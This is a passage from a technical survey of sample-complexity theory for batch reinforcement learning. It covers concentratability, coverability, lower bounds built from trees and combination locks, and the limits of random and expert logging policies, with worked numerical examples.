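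They conclude that the best data distribution for Batch is often uniform, with a coefficient of order |S||A|. If the data instead come from running an existing policy π₀, the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than π₀.

Swapping distributions on the squared error improves the guarantee in realizable classes, where n becomes proportional to (√C_π̂ + √C_π′)², but the bound still depends on C_π̂. Ross and Bagnell remove this dependence with an iterative algorithm that draws half of its new data from the current learned policy, which a batch learner cannot do. Pessimistic planning removes it without new data.

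Ross and Bagnell state that their bound is tight, meaning that it holds with equality in some problems. A small game shows this. A ball rolls into the left cup with probability 0.55 and into the right cup otherwise. The learner has only two policies, always betting on left or always betting on right, and a winning bet gives a reward of 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.9, betting on left is worth 4.95 and betting on right 4.05. Under a model that gives each cup a probability of 0.5, both policies are worth 4.5, so the planner may return the worse one and lose 0.9.

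The model's only error is e = 0.05 at the start. Suppose one record in 19 comes from the start, and the others are spread so that the ratio of occupancy to μ is the same at every pair a policy visits. Both coefficients are then 1.9, and the bound is 3.8 · 90 · 0.05/19 = 0.9.

The bound is tight for the worst case of one procedure, so a different algorithm could still do better. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) changes both the fitting objective and how the policy is computed, and reports tighter performance bounds than Ross and Bagnell's for the two resulting algorithms.

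### Chen and Jiang's bound through value functions

Chen and Jiang reach a bound that is linear in C without the simulation lemma. Their Corollary 6 states that, for a realizable class of models, some algorithm finds a policy within ε · V_max of the optimum, where V_max is the largest possible value, with probability at least 1−δ if

n = O( C ln(|𝓜|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴) )

The algorithm uses the model class to build classes of value functions and then learns a value function directly, without picking a best-fitting model.

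The Bellman update T replaces f(s, a) with the reward plus γ times the expected value of max f(s′, a′) at the next state. The optimal value function Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged, so a learner could look for a function f that differs little from Tf on average over μ. It cannot measure this difference directly because each record contains one random next state, not the expectation over next states. The average squared gap between f(s, a) and r + γ max f(s′, a′) also includes variance from the random s′, so it penalizes functions whose value varies a lot between possible next states.

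Chen and Jiang's algorithm corrects for this with a second class of functions, 𝓖. For each f, it finds the function in 𝓖 that best predicts r + γ max f(s′, a′) and subtracts that function's squared error from f's. The subtracted error estimates the part due to randomness. The algorithm then chooses the f with the smallest remainder. Its guarantee requires Q* to be in the first class, 𝓕, and Tf to be in 𝓖 for every f in 𝓕. The second condition can be hard to meet without a model class, which is why value-function methods usually need more than realizability.

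A learner with a model class can build 𝓕 and 𝓖 to satisfy both conditions. It plans in every candidate model and puts the resulting optimal value functions in 𝓕. It then applies every candidate's Bellman update to every function in 𝓕 and puts the results in 𝓖. Since the true model is a candidate, Q* is in 𝓕 and the true update of each f is in 𝓖. The logarithms of the two sizes are at most ln|𝓜| and 2 ln|𝓜|, so the bound grows only by a constant factor. The construction can take a lot of computation, however, since for the robot arm's million models 𝓕 has up to a million functions and 𝓖 up to a trillion. Chen and Jiang describe the result as information-theoretic, meaning that it bounds the data needed but not the computing time.

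As in the direct derivation, the coefficient enters here when the expectation of a squared error is changed from a policy's distribution to μ, so n is again proportional to C. Both formulas contain (1−γ)⁴, but their dependence on the horizon differs because Chen and Jiang measure error as a fraction of V_max, which is 1/(1−γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the direct derivation measures it in units of reward. The table gives both bounds on each scale, omitting constants and the common factor C ln(|𝓜|/δ).

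| Route | Error of ε in units of reward | Error of ε · V_max |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) |
| Value functions (Chen and Jiang) | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) |

On a common scale, the direct derivation's bound on n is smaller by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The value-function proof introduces a factor of 1/(1−γ) when it bounds the distance from Q* by the Bellman error, and another when it bounds the resulting policy's loss by that distance. The direct derivation has only one such factor besides V_max. Solving for n squares the error bound, so the extra factor becomes 1/(1−γ)².

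The advantage also appears in other analyses. Jiang notes that the error of popular value-based planning methods often grows with the square of the horizon, while the error of model-based planning grows linearly, which is the best that methods learning from single transitions can achieve in general. Uehara and Sun's guarantee for a pessimistic learner has the same horizon factor as the direct derivation.

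### Environments that vary with a context

Nair and Doshi-Velez extend the bound to a family of environments. Each environment has a context that the learner can observe, such as the weight and wingspan of a drone or the characteristics of a patient. The context affects the transitions, and the learner fits one model that takes it as an input. Episodes last L steps without discounting, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The data consist of m contexts drawn at random, with L independent transitions from μ for each. The bound is

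m = O( C L⁶ log(L|𝓗|/δ) / ε² )

where 𝓗 is the class of candidate models and ε is in units of reward. The coefficient is now the largest ratio over all contexts as well as all policies and steps. A single μ has to cover what policies can do with the heaviest drone and with the lightest, so C is at least as large as it would be for any one of them.

The sixth power of L matches the sixth power of 1/(1−γ) in Chen and Jiang's bound when that bound is stated in units of reward. But m is the number of contexts, so the number of transitions is mL, which grows like L⁷. The extra factor of L appears because the proof fits the value function for each step to only one transition per context.

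The direct derivation also works here and gives a lower power of L than the stated rate. A wrong transition at step t can change only the rewards of the L − t steps after it, and these counts add up to less than L²/2 over an episode. The simulation error of a policy is therefore at most L²/2 times its average prediction error at the worst single step. C bounds the ratio of the policy's state-action distribution to μ at every step, so the two simulation errors together are at most L² √(2C ln(|𝓗|/δ)/m). Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for m gives 2C L⁴ ln(|𝓗|/δ)/ε². At L = 10, this removes a factor of 100 from the stated rate.

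Nair and Doshi-Velez derive their model-based bound from one for fitted Q-iteration, and this step requires more than their statement suggests. Fitted Q-iteration takes both the current function and the next one from a single class 𝓕. Their detailed error bound, in an appendix, therefore contains a term for how far the Bellman update of a function in 𝓕 can fall outside 𝓕, which does not shrink with more data. They obtain the model-based result by constructing 𝓕 from 𝓗, but do not give the construction.

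If 𝓕 consists of the optimal value functions of all candidate models, it contains Q*, but that is not enough. During learning, the current function may be the optimal value function of a wrong model, and applying the true Bellman update to it usually gives a function that is optimal for no model in the class. Chen and Jiang put these updated functions in a second class, 𝓖, which fitted Q-iteration does not have.

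A larger class of value functions closes the gap. Its construction starts with the reward function and, for each further step, applies every candidate model's Bellman update to all functions obtained so far. The true model is a candidate, so the true update of any function for one step is in the class for the next. After L steps the class may contain nearly |𝓗|^L functions, so the logarithm of its size is up to L ln|𝓗| and the bound grows from L⁶ to L⁷. Replacing fitted Q-iteration with Chen and Jiang's two-class algorithm avoids the extra factor. A realizable model class is therefore sufficient, but fitted Q-iteration needs a much larger class of value functions to reach the guarantee than the stated rate allows for.

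### Models fitted with other losses

All of these model-based guarantees depend on the loss used to fit the model. Maximum likelihood controls e, but much of deep reinforcement learning uses a different loss. Jiang sees this as a likely reason why model-based methods have a reputation for errors that compound over time, even though the theory gives an error that is only linear in the horizon.

A common choice is a network trained to predict a single next state by minimizing the squared distance to the observed one. A prediction that is off by one millimeter in a cart's position has a tiny loss. But as a probability distribution, it has no overlap with the true one, so e = 1, the largest possible error, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Jiang cites work from 2017 in which models trained on raw pixels easily generated images that the real system could never produce.

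Squared distance is a sound choice if the value function is smooth, meaning that two states at distance x differ in value by at most Kx. A prediction that is off by x then changes the value of the next state by at most Kx. This quantity can replace e/(1−γ) in the simulation lemma, and the swap from d^π to μ works as before. Squared distance suits linear control problems with Gaussian noise because it is also the maximum-likelihood loss there.

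Another loss trains the model to predict only rewards, over several steps, from the recorded actions. MuZero, a game-playing program from 2020, popularized this approach. Jiang shows that in a random environment this loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one, even with unlimited data. In his example, the data come from uniformly random actions, and the first step leads at random to state A or state C. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. A wrong model always leads to a third state B, where both actions give a reward of ½.

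The true model samples a state independently of the recorded one, so its expected squared error is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½, so its expected squared error is ¼. It also gives the best policy a value of ½, when the true value is 1.

In deterministic environments, unlimited data would solve the problem, but the concentratability coefficient no longer determines how much data is needed. Jiang constructs a case in which the ratio of the policy's state-action probabilities to those of the data never exceeds 2, yet the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with episode length. The relevant ratio compares the probabilities of whole action sequences. If, at each of 20 steps, the policy takes an action that has probability ½ in the data, that ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

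## Environments that allow or rule out good coverage

The sample-complexity bounds grow in proportion to C, so anyone who can influence data collection benefits from choosing a μ with a small C. Some environments have no such μ, but one can exist even when the number of states is enormous.

### A tree with one better leaf

Chen and Jiang's Theorem 4 uses a tree-shaped environment taken from a 2016 paper by Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford. The learner starts at the root and makes H choices in a row, each among A actions. Every action always leads to a new state that no other sequence of actions reaches, so the last choice leads to one of A^H leaves. Only the leaves give rewards. The reward is 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, except at one special leaf, where it is 1 with probability ½ + ε. The learner knows everything about the environment except which leaf is special.

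Chen and Jiang set H to 1/(1−γ), rounded down, so discounting shrinks the leaf rewards only by a constant factor, about 0.35 at γ = 0.9. Their models differ in rewards but not in transitions. Nair and Doshi-Velez use a related tree in which the last action leads at random to a state with reward 1 or reward 0, so the learner can know all the rewards and only the transition probabilities are unknown.

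In a tree with A^H leaves, C is at least A^H for every μ. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, so μ must give it a probability of at least 1/C, as in the combination lock, and these probabilities can't sum to more than 1. The combination lock also has exponentially many action sequences, but C need not be exponential there because all wrong moves lead to the same dead state.

The model class has one candidate per leaf, including the true model, so ln|𝓜| = H ln A, which grows only linearly with the horizon. Chen and Jiang build their value-function classes from it in the same way as for their upper bound, so these classes also contain every function the learner needs, and the logarithms of their sizes are small. A large data requirement therefore cannot be due to a missing function or the size of a class.

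### How many records the tree needs

The learner has to find one slightly biased coin among K = A^H coins. Only records of last moves help, because all other transitions are the same in every model, and each such record is one flip of one coin. Suppose the learner gets N flips and may distribute them over the coins as it likes. Averaged over the possible positions of the special leaf, the standard argument for such problems gives

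Pr(the learner names the special leaf) ≤ 1/K + √(κN/K), with κ = −¼ ln(1 − 4ε²)

For small ε, κ is close to ε², so a success probability near 1 requires N to be about A^H/ε².

With A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves and A^H/ε² is about 105 million. By the inequality, identifying the special leaf with 95 percent probability takes at least 93 million flips. Yet ln|𝓜| is only 13.9, about the same as for the robot arm's million models.

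A learner that cannot adapt its choices as results come in needs still more records. With 100 records per leaf, the special leaf has about 60 wins, but at least one of the million ordinary leaves almost certainly has 72 or more. About 3,400 records per leaf, or 3.5 billion in total, are enough to find the special leaf with 95 percent probability.

Chen and Jiang's proof starts from a 2016 result that even a learner that explores, choosing each episode's actions based on earlier ones, needs on the order of A^H ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes. The transitions are deterministic and the same in every model, so an exploring learner can produce a record of any state-action pair by taking the actions that lead to it. It can therefore imitate any batch algorithm running on data from any μ. This means the lower bound also applies to batch algorithms, whatever μ is, so none of them has a sample complexity polynomial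 in A, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε, 1/δ and the logarithms of the class sizes.

A learner also fails when μ gives zero probability to an important action. Chen and Jiang consider this failure trivial because it comes from an adversarial choice of data, and better data would remove it. In the tree, the learner fails even when it chooses μ itself. Chen and Jiang conclude that a bound on C restricts the environment as well as the data, and perhaps the environment more.

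The theorem is about the hardest model in a large family, so some problems with the same environment can be easy even when C is large. For example, if the designer knew the special leaf was one of two, a few hundred records of those two leaves would be enough, although C would still be over a million.

Li (2025) generalizes the 2016 result in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. In the worst case, the number of samples needed is at least of order 1/ε² times the smallest of A^H, the number of policies under consideration, and the number of state-action pairs. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state-action pair. The bound is achievable up to logarithmic factors. If there are few policies, the learner can try each one, and if there are few state-action pairs, it can estimate a full table. If A^H is small, it can act at random and pick out the episodes that match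 each policy. In the example tree, all three numbers are above a million.

### Bounds that grow with the number of models and contexts

Nair and Doshi-Velez adapt the construction to environments that vary with a context. Transferring the tree directly gives a lower bound of order A^L/(Lε²) contexts for episodes of L steps. The bound is divided by L because each context supplies L records, all of which can be coin flips. They then add two variants.

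The first variant has K actions and a class 𝓗 of K candidate models. Each episode has L rounds. In the first round, one action gives a reward with probability ½ + 3ε/2 and the others with probability ½. In later rounds, every action gives a reward with probability ½. A learner that plays whole episodes gets only one informative sample from each, so it needs on the order of K/ε² episodes. Since K = |𝓗|, this requirement is proportional to the size of the class rather than its logarithm.

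The second variant makes the requirement grow with the number of contexts, |Θ|. Nair and Doshi-Velez do this with K actions, K contexts and only K models. The small class matters because, if every context were a separate problem with data useless for the others, the class would need a model for every combination of answers. Its size would be exponential in |Θ|, and ln|𝓗| alone would explain the growth. In their construction, the best action in context i under model j is number i + j, wrapping around after K. Any two models have different best actions in every context, so a learner that chooses the wrong model picks a worse action every time. With fewer than K/(162ε²L) contexts, the learner finds the right model with probability at most 2/3. On a tree, the same idea gives a bound of order |Θ|/(Lε²) for a class of |Θ| models.

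These results are compatible with an upper bound that depends on |𝓗| only through ln|𝓗|, because C also grows. C is at least the number of actions, and both variants have as many actions as models. The growth with contexts has the same cause. In the second variant, each record tests one of the K models, just as each flip in the tree tests one leaf. Adding contexts without adding actions would not change the requirement.

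### The printed bound for passively drawn data

For data that come from a fixed μ, without exploration, Nair and Doshi-Velez print a stronger lower bound on the number of contexts, stated as an expectation over leaves drawn from μ:

m = Ω( C·A^L / (Lε²) )

This conflicts with their own upper bound, O(C L⁶ log(L|𝓗|/δ)/ε²). In the tree, |𝓗| is about A^L, so the logarithm grows only linearly with L. Dividing the lower bound by the upper one cancels C and ε and leaves

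A^L / (L⁷ ln(L·A^L/δ))

which grows without limit. With A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the ratio is about 25 at L = 20 and about 1.1 million at L = 30. No constants can reconcile the two bounds at every horizon. The proof of the upper bound does have a gap, but closing it costs at most one more factor of L, which is nowhere near enough to remove the conflict.

A direct calculation for the tree shows how much data is sufficient. Every last move has probability at least 1/C under μ, so n records contain about n/C flips of every coin or more. The learner picks the leaf with the highest observed frequency. This can fail only if the special leaf's frequency falls to ½ + ε/2 or another leaf's frequency rises to it. For any one leaf, the chance of that is at most about e^(−nε²/(2C)). Adding up the A^L leaves and setting the total equal to δ gives

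n = 2C ln(A^L/δ)/ε²

records, or n/L contexts. At A = 4, L = 10 and δ = 0.05, the printed bound, taken without its unstated constant, is about 31,000 times as large.

In the other direction, if two leaves have the lowest coverage, with probability 1/C each, telling which of them is special takes on the order of C/ε² records, as in the earlier problem with two models. If only one leaf is that rare, the learner can sometimes find it by eliminating the others, and needs fewer records. Learning the tree therefore takes on the order of C/ε² records, or C/(Lε²) contexts, up to the logarithm.

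The printed bound counts the exponential factor twice, since C is already at least A^L in the tree. It takes about C records to see each flip of a given coin, but one dataset contains flips of all the coins, so there is no need to repeat this wait for every leaf. Repeating it is one way to arrive at the product. The paper's appendix proves the bounds for models and contexts but not this one. The paper's conclusion that a linear dependence on C is unavoidable still holds after the correction.

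### Coverability

Since even the best μ can have a huge C, it makes sense to treat the best achievable value as a property of the environment. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call it coverability. The μ that achieves it may take perfect knowledge of the environment to design. It has an equivalent form as a sum over all state-action pairs:

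coverability = Σ max Pr(sₕ = s, aₕ = a)

where the maximum runs over policies and time steps. Each term is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the pair.

By the definition of C, μ must give each pair at least 1/C times its highest reach probability. Since μ sums to 1, C is at least the sum of these highest probabilities over all pairs. Choosing μ proportional to them makes C equal to this sum.

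The sum counts each state-action pair with a weight equal to the highest probability that any policy has of reaching it. In the example tree every weight is 1, so coverability is 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100. If patients move to a uniformly random state regardless of treatment, each pair has weight 1/|S|, and the sum equals the number of treatments.

Xie and colleagues allow a separate μ for each time step and take the largest of the per-step sums. The result is between 1/H of the value for a single μ and that full value. For the tree, the largest sum is 1,048,576, which comes from the last level. For the lock, it is 4, compared with 42 for a single μ.

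Coverability also depends on which policies the learner considers. In one class described by Li, each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. In a tree with two actions and ten steps, these policies reach only 11 of the 1,024 leaves. Li defines the spanning capacity of a policy class as the largest coverability it can have in any environment, and some deterministic environment always attains it. Restricting the policy class benefits a planner only if the planner returns policies from that class.

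### Few hidden states behind many observations

Coverability can be small in a very large state space if a few hidden conditions determine what happens. Chen and Jiang's example is a robot that moves between the squares of a grid and sees only camera images. There are far more possible images than squares, but the square determines the outcome of the robot's actions.

In general, let Z be the set of hidden states. Actions change the hidden state, and hidden state z produces observation s with probability q(s | z). Chen and Jiang assume that the current observation is enough to predict what follows, so the observations can serve as the states of an MDP. Their Proposition 5 then gives a μ with

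C = |Z||A|

however many observations there are.

The highest probabilities with which any policy can reach each observation-action pair sum to at most |Z||A|. No policy can make observation s more likely than the sum of q(s | z) over all hidden states z, because the probability of being in any one hidden state is at most 1. Each q(· | z) sums to 1, so adding this bound up over the observations gives |Z|, and adding up over the actions as well gives |Z||A|.

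Suppose the disease in the earlier medical example has 50 stages, and a patient's stage produces the 30 yes-or-no findings and determines how the patient responds to the ten treatments. Then some data distribution μ has a concentratability coefficient C of at most 500.

| Environment | State-action pairs | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 4 actions and 10 steps | 1,398,100 | 1,398,100 |
| Patients whose next state is uniformly random | 10.7 billion | 10 |
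| Patients with 50 hidden disease stages | 10.7 billion | at most 500 |

One suitable μ picks a hidden state uniformly at random, draws an observation from it and picks an action uniformly, but sampling from this μ requires access to the hidden states. Chen and Jiang's proof constructs a more practical one from the state distributions that policies produce. Each of these is a mixture of the same |Z| observation distributions, so the proof can select at most |Z| of the policies' distributions such that every other one is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. No policy then visits any state more than |Z| times as often as the average of the selected distributions does, and choosing actions at random contributes a further factor of |A|. Someone who knew the right policies could collect the data by running each of them up to a certain step and then acting at random.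 Chen and Jiang add that similar results hold for other structures, such as low-rank transition matrices.

Xie and colleagues extend the result to observations that contain irrelevant noise. Suppose the robot's camera also shows the weather, which changes over time but not in response to the robot. The number of states is then the number of squares times the number of weather conditions. A policy can also make the robot's position depend on the weather, for instance by going north only when it rains. Xie and colleagues prove that such noise still never raises the per-step version of coverability. Given any sequence of weather conditions, no policy reaches a square with higher probability than the best policy for that square. The probability of a square and a weather condition occurring together is therefore at most the probability of the weather condition times the highest probability of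 reaching the square. The weather probabilities sum to 1, so the total over all combinations is no larger than the total over squares without the noise.

### Finding good data and being given bad data

A learner that can interact with the environment does not need to know the good μ in advance. Xie and colleagues prove this for an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every value function that is consistent with the data so far and acts on the one that predicts the highest total reward. If the rewards of an episode add up to at most 1, then over T episodes the algorithm's total loss compared with the optimal policy is at most of order

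H √(C_cov · T · log(TH|𝓕|/δ) · log T)

where C_cov is the per-step coverability, so the average loss per episode shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The value-function class 𝓕 must contain the Bellman update of each of its members.

This works because the learner's predictions for a new policy can be far off only at state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely visited. The proof treats a pair as unexplored until the earlier policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to C_cov times its probability under the best μ. Over the whole run, expected visits to unexplored pairs total at most 2C_cov per time step. In the tree, this bound is about two million.

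Several recent papers use coverability in the same way. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to bound the difficulty of learning when the learner observes only the outcome of a whole episode. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) does the same for environments where an adversary can choose the rewards. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses it as the condition for exploration by learners that must keep their data private. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) studies the training of language models from human preferences, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In this setting, the coverability of the class of candidate language models determines how efficiently the learner can use new data.

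Low coverability means that a distribution with good coverage exists, but a learner that has only a class of candidate policies, with no model or value function, cannot in general take advantage of that distribution when it does not have it. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that there are environments with constant coverability in which every such learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a simulator that it can set to any state.

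A batch learner cannot search for a good μ, and coverability is only a lower bound on the C of its dataset. In the example of patients with 50 hidden disease stages, some μ has C of at most 500. Suppose that 1 percent of a hospital's records come from patients in one particular stage, and that doctors prescribed a certain drug in one in a thousand of those records. The stage and the drug then occur together in one record in 100,000. If some policy could bring half of all patients into that stage and then prescribe the drug, the C of this dataset is at least 50,000. If the doctors never prescribed the drug at that stage, C is infinite, even though coverability is still at most 500.

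## Datasets logged by a random policy or by an expert

A data distribution with good coverage may exist for an environment even if nobody can collect it. In medicine or driving, people usually have to approve a fixed collection procedure before they have any data or know how the environment will respond. They might choose actions at random or record what an expert does. Under a random policy, early mistakes ruin most episodes, and an expert's log contains little information about the actions the expert avoids.

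### A logging policy chosen in advance

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The designer picks one logging policy without knowing the environment. The policy chooses actions from the current state alone and stays the same throughout. Whichever policy the designer picks, there is an environment in which every learner needs at least on the order of

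A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes. Xiao and colleagues also describe this number as sufficient. That is true up to polynomial factors in many environments, but not in all.

The proof of the lower bound constructs a combination lock from the logging policy. In each position, the action that advances is the one the logging policy takes least often, so the policy takes it with probability at most 1/A. Every other action leads to the dead state. Only the last correct move earns a reward, which is random with variance 1. The lock has two versions, which differ only in whether the mean of this reward is +2ε or −2ε.

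Suppose the learner returns a policy that opens the lock with probability w. This policy falls short of the optimum by 2ε(1−w) in the first version and by 2εw in the second. One of these gaps is always at least ε, so the learner must distinguish the two versions to guarantee a gap below ε. Only records of the last move distinguish them, and an episode contains one with probability at most A^(−H).

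Each such record adds 8ε² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the datasets that the two versions produce. Over m episodes, the divergence is at most 8mε²/A^H. By a standard inequality, any rule for telling two distributions apart has error probabilities that sum to at least ½e^(−D), where D is the divergence. It follows that the learner fails with probability at least δ in one of the versions if

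m ≤ A^H ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²).

With 20 positions, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 21 million episodes. The learner needs about 20 records of the last move, and one episode in 2²⁰ contains such a record.

Favoring some actions does not solve the problem. If the logging policy takes one of two actions 90 percent of the time in every position, a lock can be built that requires the other action each time. The chance of opening the lock in one episode is then 10⁻²⁰, compared with 2⁻²⁰ under the uniformly random policy. Xiao and colleagues show that the uniformly random policy is the best choice in the worst case.

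Starting from a good policy doesn't help either. The logging policy almost never opens the lock and earns about 0, which is within 2ε of optimal in both versions. Halving that gap still takes an exponential number of episodes. A hospital whose current practice is nearly optimal could therefore need as much data to improve it as one starting from nothing.

### When the exponent is right

A lock with H positions needs H + 1 states, counting the dead state. If episodes are longer than S−1 steps, the lock can have at most S−1 positions, which is why the exponent contains a minimum.

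For the other direction, Xiao and colleagues analyze certainty-equivalent planning on the log of a uniformly random policy. Their upper bound is

S³ · A^(min(H,S)+2) · ln(1/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove the same bound for a pessimistic planner. The key step compares any policy's probability of being at a state-action pair at step t, counting from 0, with that of the random policy. They state that the ratio is at most A^min(t+1, S).

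The first part, A^(t+1), is correct because the random policy picks any given sequence of t+1 actions with probability A^(−(t+1)). The second part, A^S, is wrong. The proof treats the random policy as a random draw from the A^S deterministic policies, but when an episode returns to a state, a deterministic policy repeats its earlier action while the random policy chooses again.

Suppose an environment has two states, and the learner can stay in the first or leave it for good. A policy that always stays has probability 1 of being in the first state at the tenth step and choosing to stay. The random policy does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so the ratio is 1,024, which exceeds the stated limit of 2² = 4.

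This case does no harm, because the log contains the same pair in half of all first steps. Harm arises when progress is slow, as in a version of the lock where the right action advances the learner with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it in place. This version has ten positions, a dead state and an end state that holds the unknown reward. A policy that keeps taking the right action gets through within 200 steps more than 99 percent of the time. The random policy has to advance from each position before its first wrong action, which it does with probability 1/11. It therefore gets through all ten positions in about one of every 11¹⁰ (26 billion) episodes, while A^S is only 4,096.

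In this example, the polynomial factors in the upper bound are still large enough to make up the difference. But if the right action works less and less often and the horizon grows to match, the number of episodes needed grows with the tenth power of the horizon, while these factors grow only with the fourth. The stated number of episodes is then too small for a long enough horizon.

A corrected limit is that no policy is more than (HA)^(S−1) times as likely as the random policy to reach a given state during an episode. Whenever a policy reaches a state, it has followed a loop-free route of at most S−1 moves, possibly with detours, and those moves can be spread over the episode in at most H^(S−1) ways. The random policy makes the same moves consecutively, without detours, with at least A^(−(S−1)) times the highest probability that any choice of actions gives them.

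Xiao and colleagues' exponent is therefore right if transitions are deterministic or if episodes are shorter than the number of states. In long episodes with slow, random progress, the base can grow from A to something closer to HA. Their lower bound still holds, as does their conclusion that the problem is tractable if either the horizon or the number of states is fixed.

They also prove that the required amount of data is infinite when the goal is the average reward per step over an unlimited run. The construction also uses a slow transition. After the last position, the learner moves on to the reward with a small probability p and otherwise returns to the start. A persistent policy always reaches the reward eventually, but the amount of data the learner needs grows like 1/p, and p can be arbitrarily small.

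### Changing the policy, or sampling pairs directly

The lock is easy for a learner that can change its policy between episodes. The learner avoids any action that has led to the dead state, so it fails to open the 20-position lock in at most 20 episodes. After that it can open the lock every time, and about 70 openings are enough to tell a mean reward of +0.2 from −0.2 with 95 percent confidence. The total is under 100 episodes, compared with 21 million for a fixed logging policy.

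The same holds in general. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm that explores without using rewards and can then compute near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions. For small ε, it needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later algorithms whose bounds are also polynomial, with lower powers of H.

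A learner that can revise its policy a few times, for instance once a year after a safety review, falls between these extremes. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that such a learner needs at least on the order of H/log_A(K) batches, each with a fixed policy, if its total loss over K episodes is to grow no faster than √K times a polynomial in S, A and H.

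In the lock, for example, a fixed policy run for K episodes gets through only about log_A(K) positions whose correct actions are still unknown. With two actions and a million episodes, that is about 20 positions, so a lock with 200 positions takes about ten rounds of collecting data and revising the policy.

The usual assumption of independent draws from μ makes a large difference here, because if the designer can sample state-action pairs directly, a uniform distribution is enough for a polynomial guarantee. Xiao and colleagues cite an upper bound of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, up to logarithmic factors, and prove a matching lower bound for learners that return memoryless policies.

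In the 20-position lock, one in 42 uniformly drawn records shows the last move, so collecting 70 such records takes about 2,900 draws. These proportions stay the same however difficult the environment is, but when a policy generates the data, how often each state appears depends on the environment. This is why the lock's C is much smaller under uniform data than under the random policy's log. However, a hospital cannot sample state-action pairs directly, because it cannot put a patient into a chosen condition.

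### How often random data are good enough

Few environments are combination locks. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed complete transition tables for 155 deterministic benchmark environments, including Atari games and gridworlds. In 104 of them, it is optimal to always choose the action that would have the highest expected return if all later actions were random. PPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm that explores at random, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

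A random policy's log is a natural source for estimating these values, so it can be enough to find an optimal policy in many benchmarks. But the property alone does not guarantee that a small log is enough. The lock has it too, since choosing the higher-valued action in each position opens the lock. In the first position, however, the right action is worth 2⁻¹⁹ to a learner that acts at random afterwards and the wrong action is worth 0, so it takes an enormous number of random episodes to detect the difference.

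Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an effective horizon, which differs from the 1/(1−γ) of the discounted setting. It combines the number of steps the learner has to plan ahead with the number of random episodes it needs to evaluate each plan. Their bounds are exponential only in this quantity, which is much smaller than the full horizon in most of their environments. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to random transitions. The algorithms in both papers interact with the environment and explore from the states their earlier choices lead to. A learner with a fixed log cannot do that, so these results are only indirect evidence about batch learning.

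### An expert's log and two candidate models

An expert's log, by contrast, covers the states that matter to the expert very well, but it may contain only one action in each of them. Nair and Doshi-Velez prove in their Theorem 5.1 that a model-based learner can fail with such a log however much data it has, even if it has only two candidate models and one of them is true.

Their environments are trees in which only the last move matters, and the best last move depends on a context that the learner can observe. A small version has three yes-or-no treatment decisions, which lead to eight branches, and seven types of patient. The expert always takes branch 8. Each branch leads to a reward of 1 with some probability and to 0 otherwise:

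- Branch 8 has probability ½ + ε/2, which is 0.550 at ε = 0.1.
- For each patient type, one of the other seven branches is the best, with probability ½ + 4ε/3, or 0.633.
- The remaining six branches have probability 0.500.

The expert is therefore 5ε/6 below the optimum, or 0.083 at ε = 0.1, which counts as near-optimal. The two candidate models agree on all of this except which branch is best for each type of patient, and they disagree about that for every type. In model 1, branch 1 is best for type 1, branch 2 for type 2, and so on. In model 2, the best branches shift by one, so branch 2 is best for type 1 and branch 1 is best for type 7.

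For a patient of type 1, the possible choices have these values:

| Choice | Value if model 1 is true | Value if model 2 is true | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 8 (the expert's) | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Branch 1 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Branch 2 | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Any other branch | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Branch 1 or 2, by coin flip | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 |

Every record in the expert's log comes from the path to branch 8, where the models make identical predictions. Any such dataset is therefore equally likely under both models, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish them. No other selection rule does better in the worst case. Suppose a rule picks model 1 with probability q. The data have the same distribution whichever model is true, so q is also the same. The rule is wrong with probability 1−q if model 1 is true and q if model 2 is true, and one of these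 is at least ½.

Nair and Doshi-Velez assume that the learner must return one model from the class and that an oracle then computes the best deterministic policy for it. If the model is wrong, the policy sends every patient to a branch with value 0.500, which is 0.133 below the optimum and outside the tolerance of 0.1. The learner fails as often with a million records as with ten. Imitation predicts the expert's action, which is always the same, and achieves a value of 0.550.

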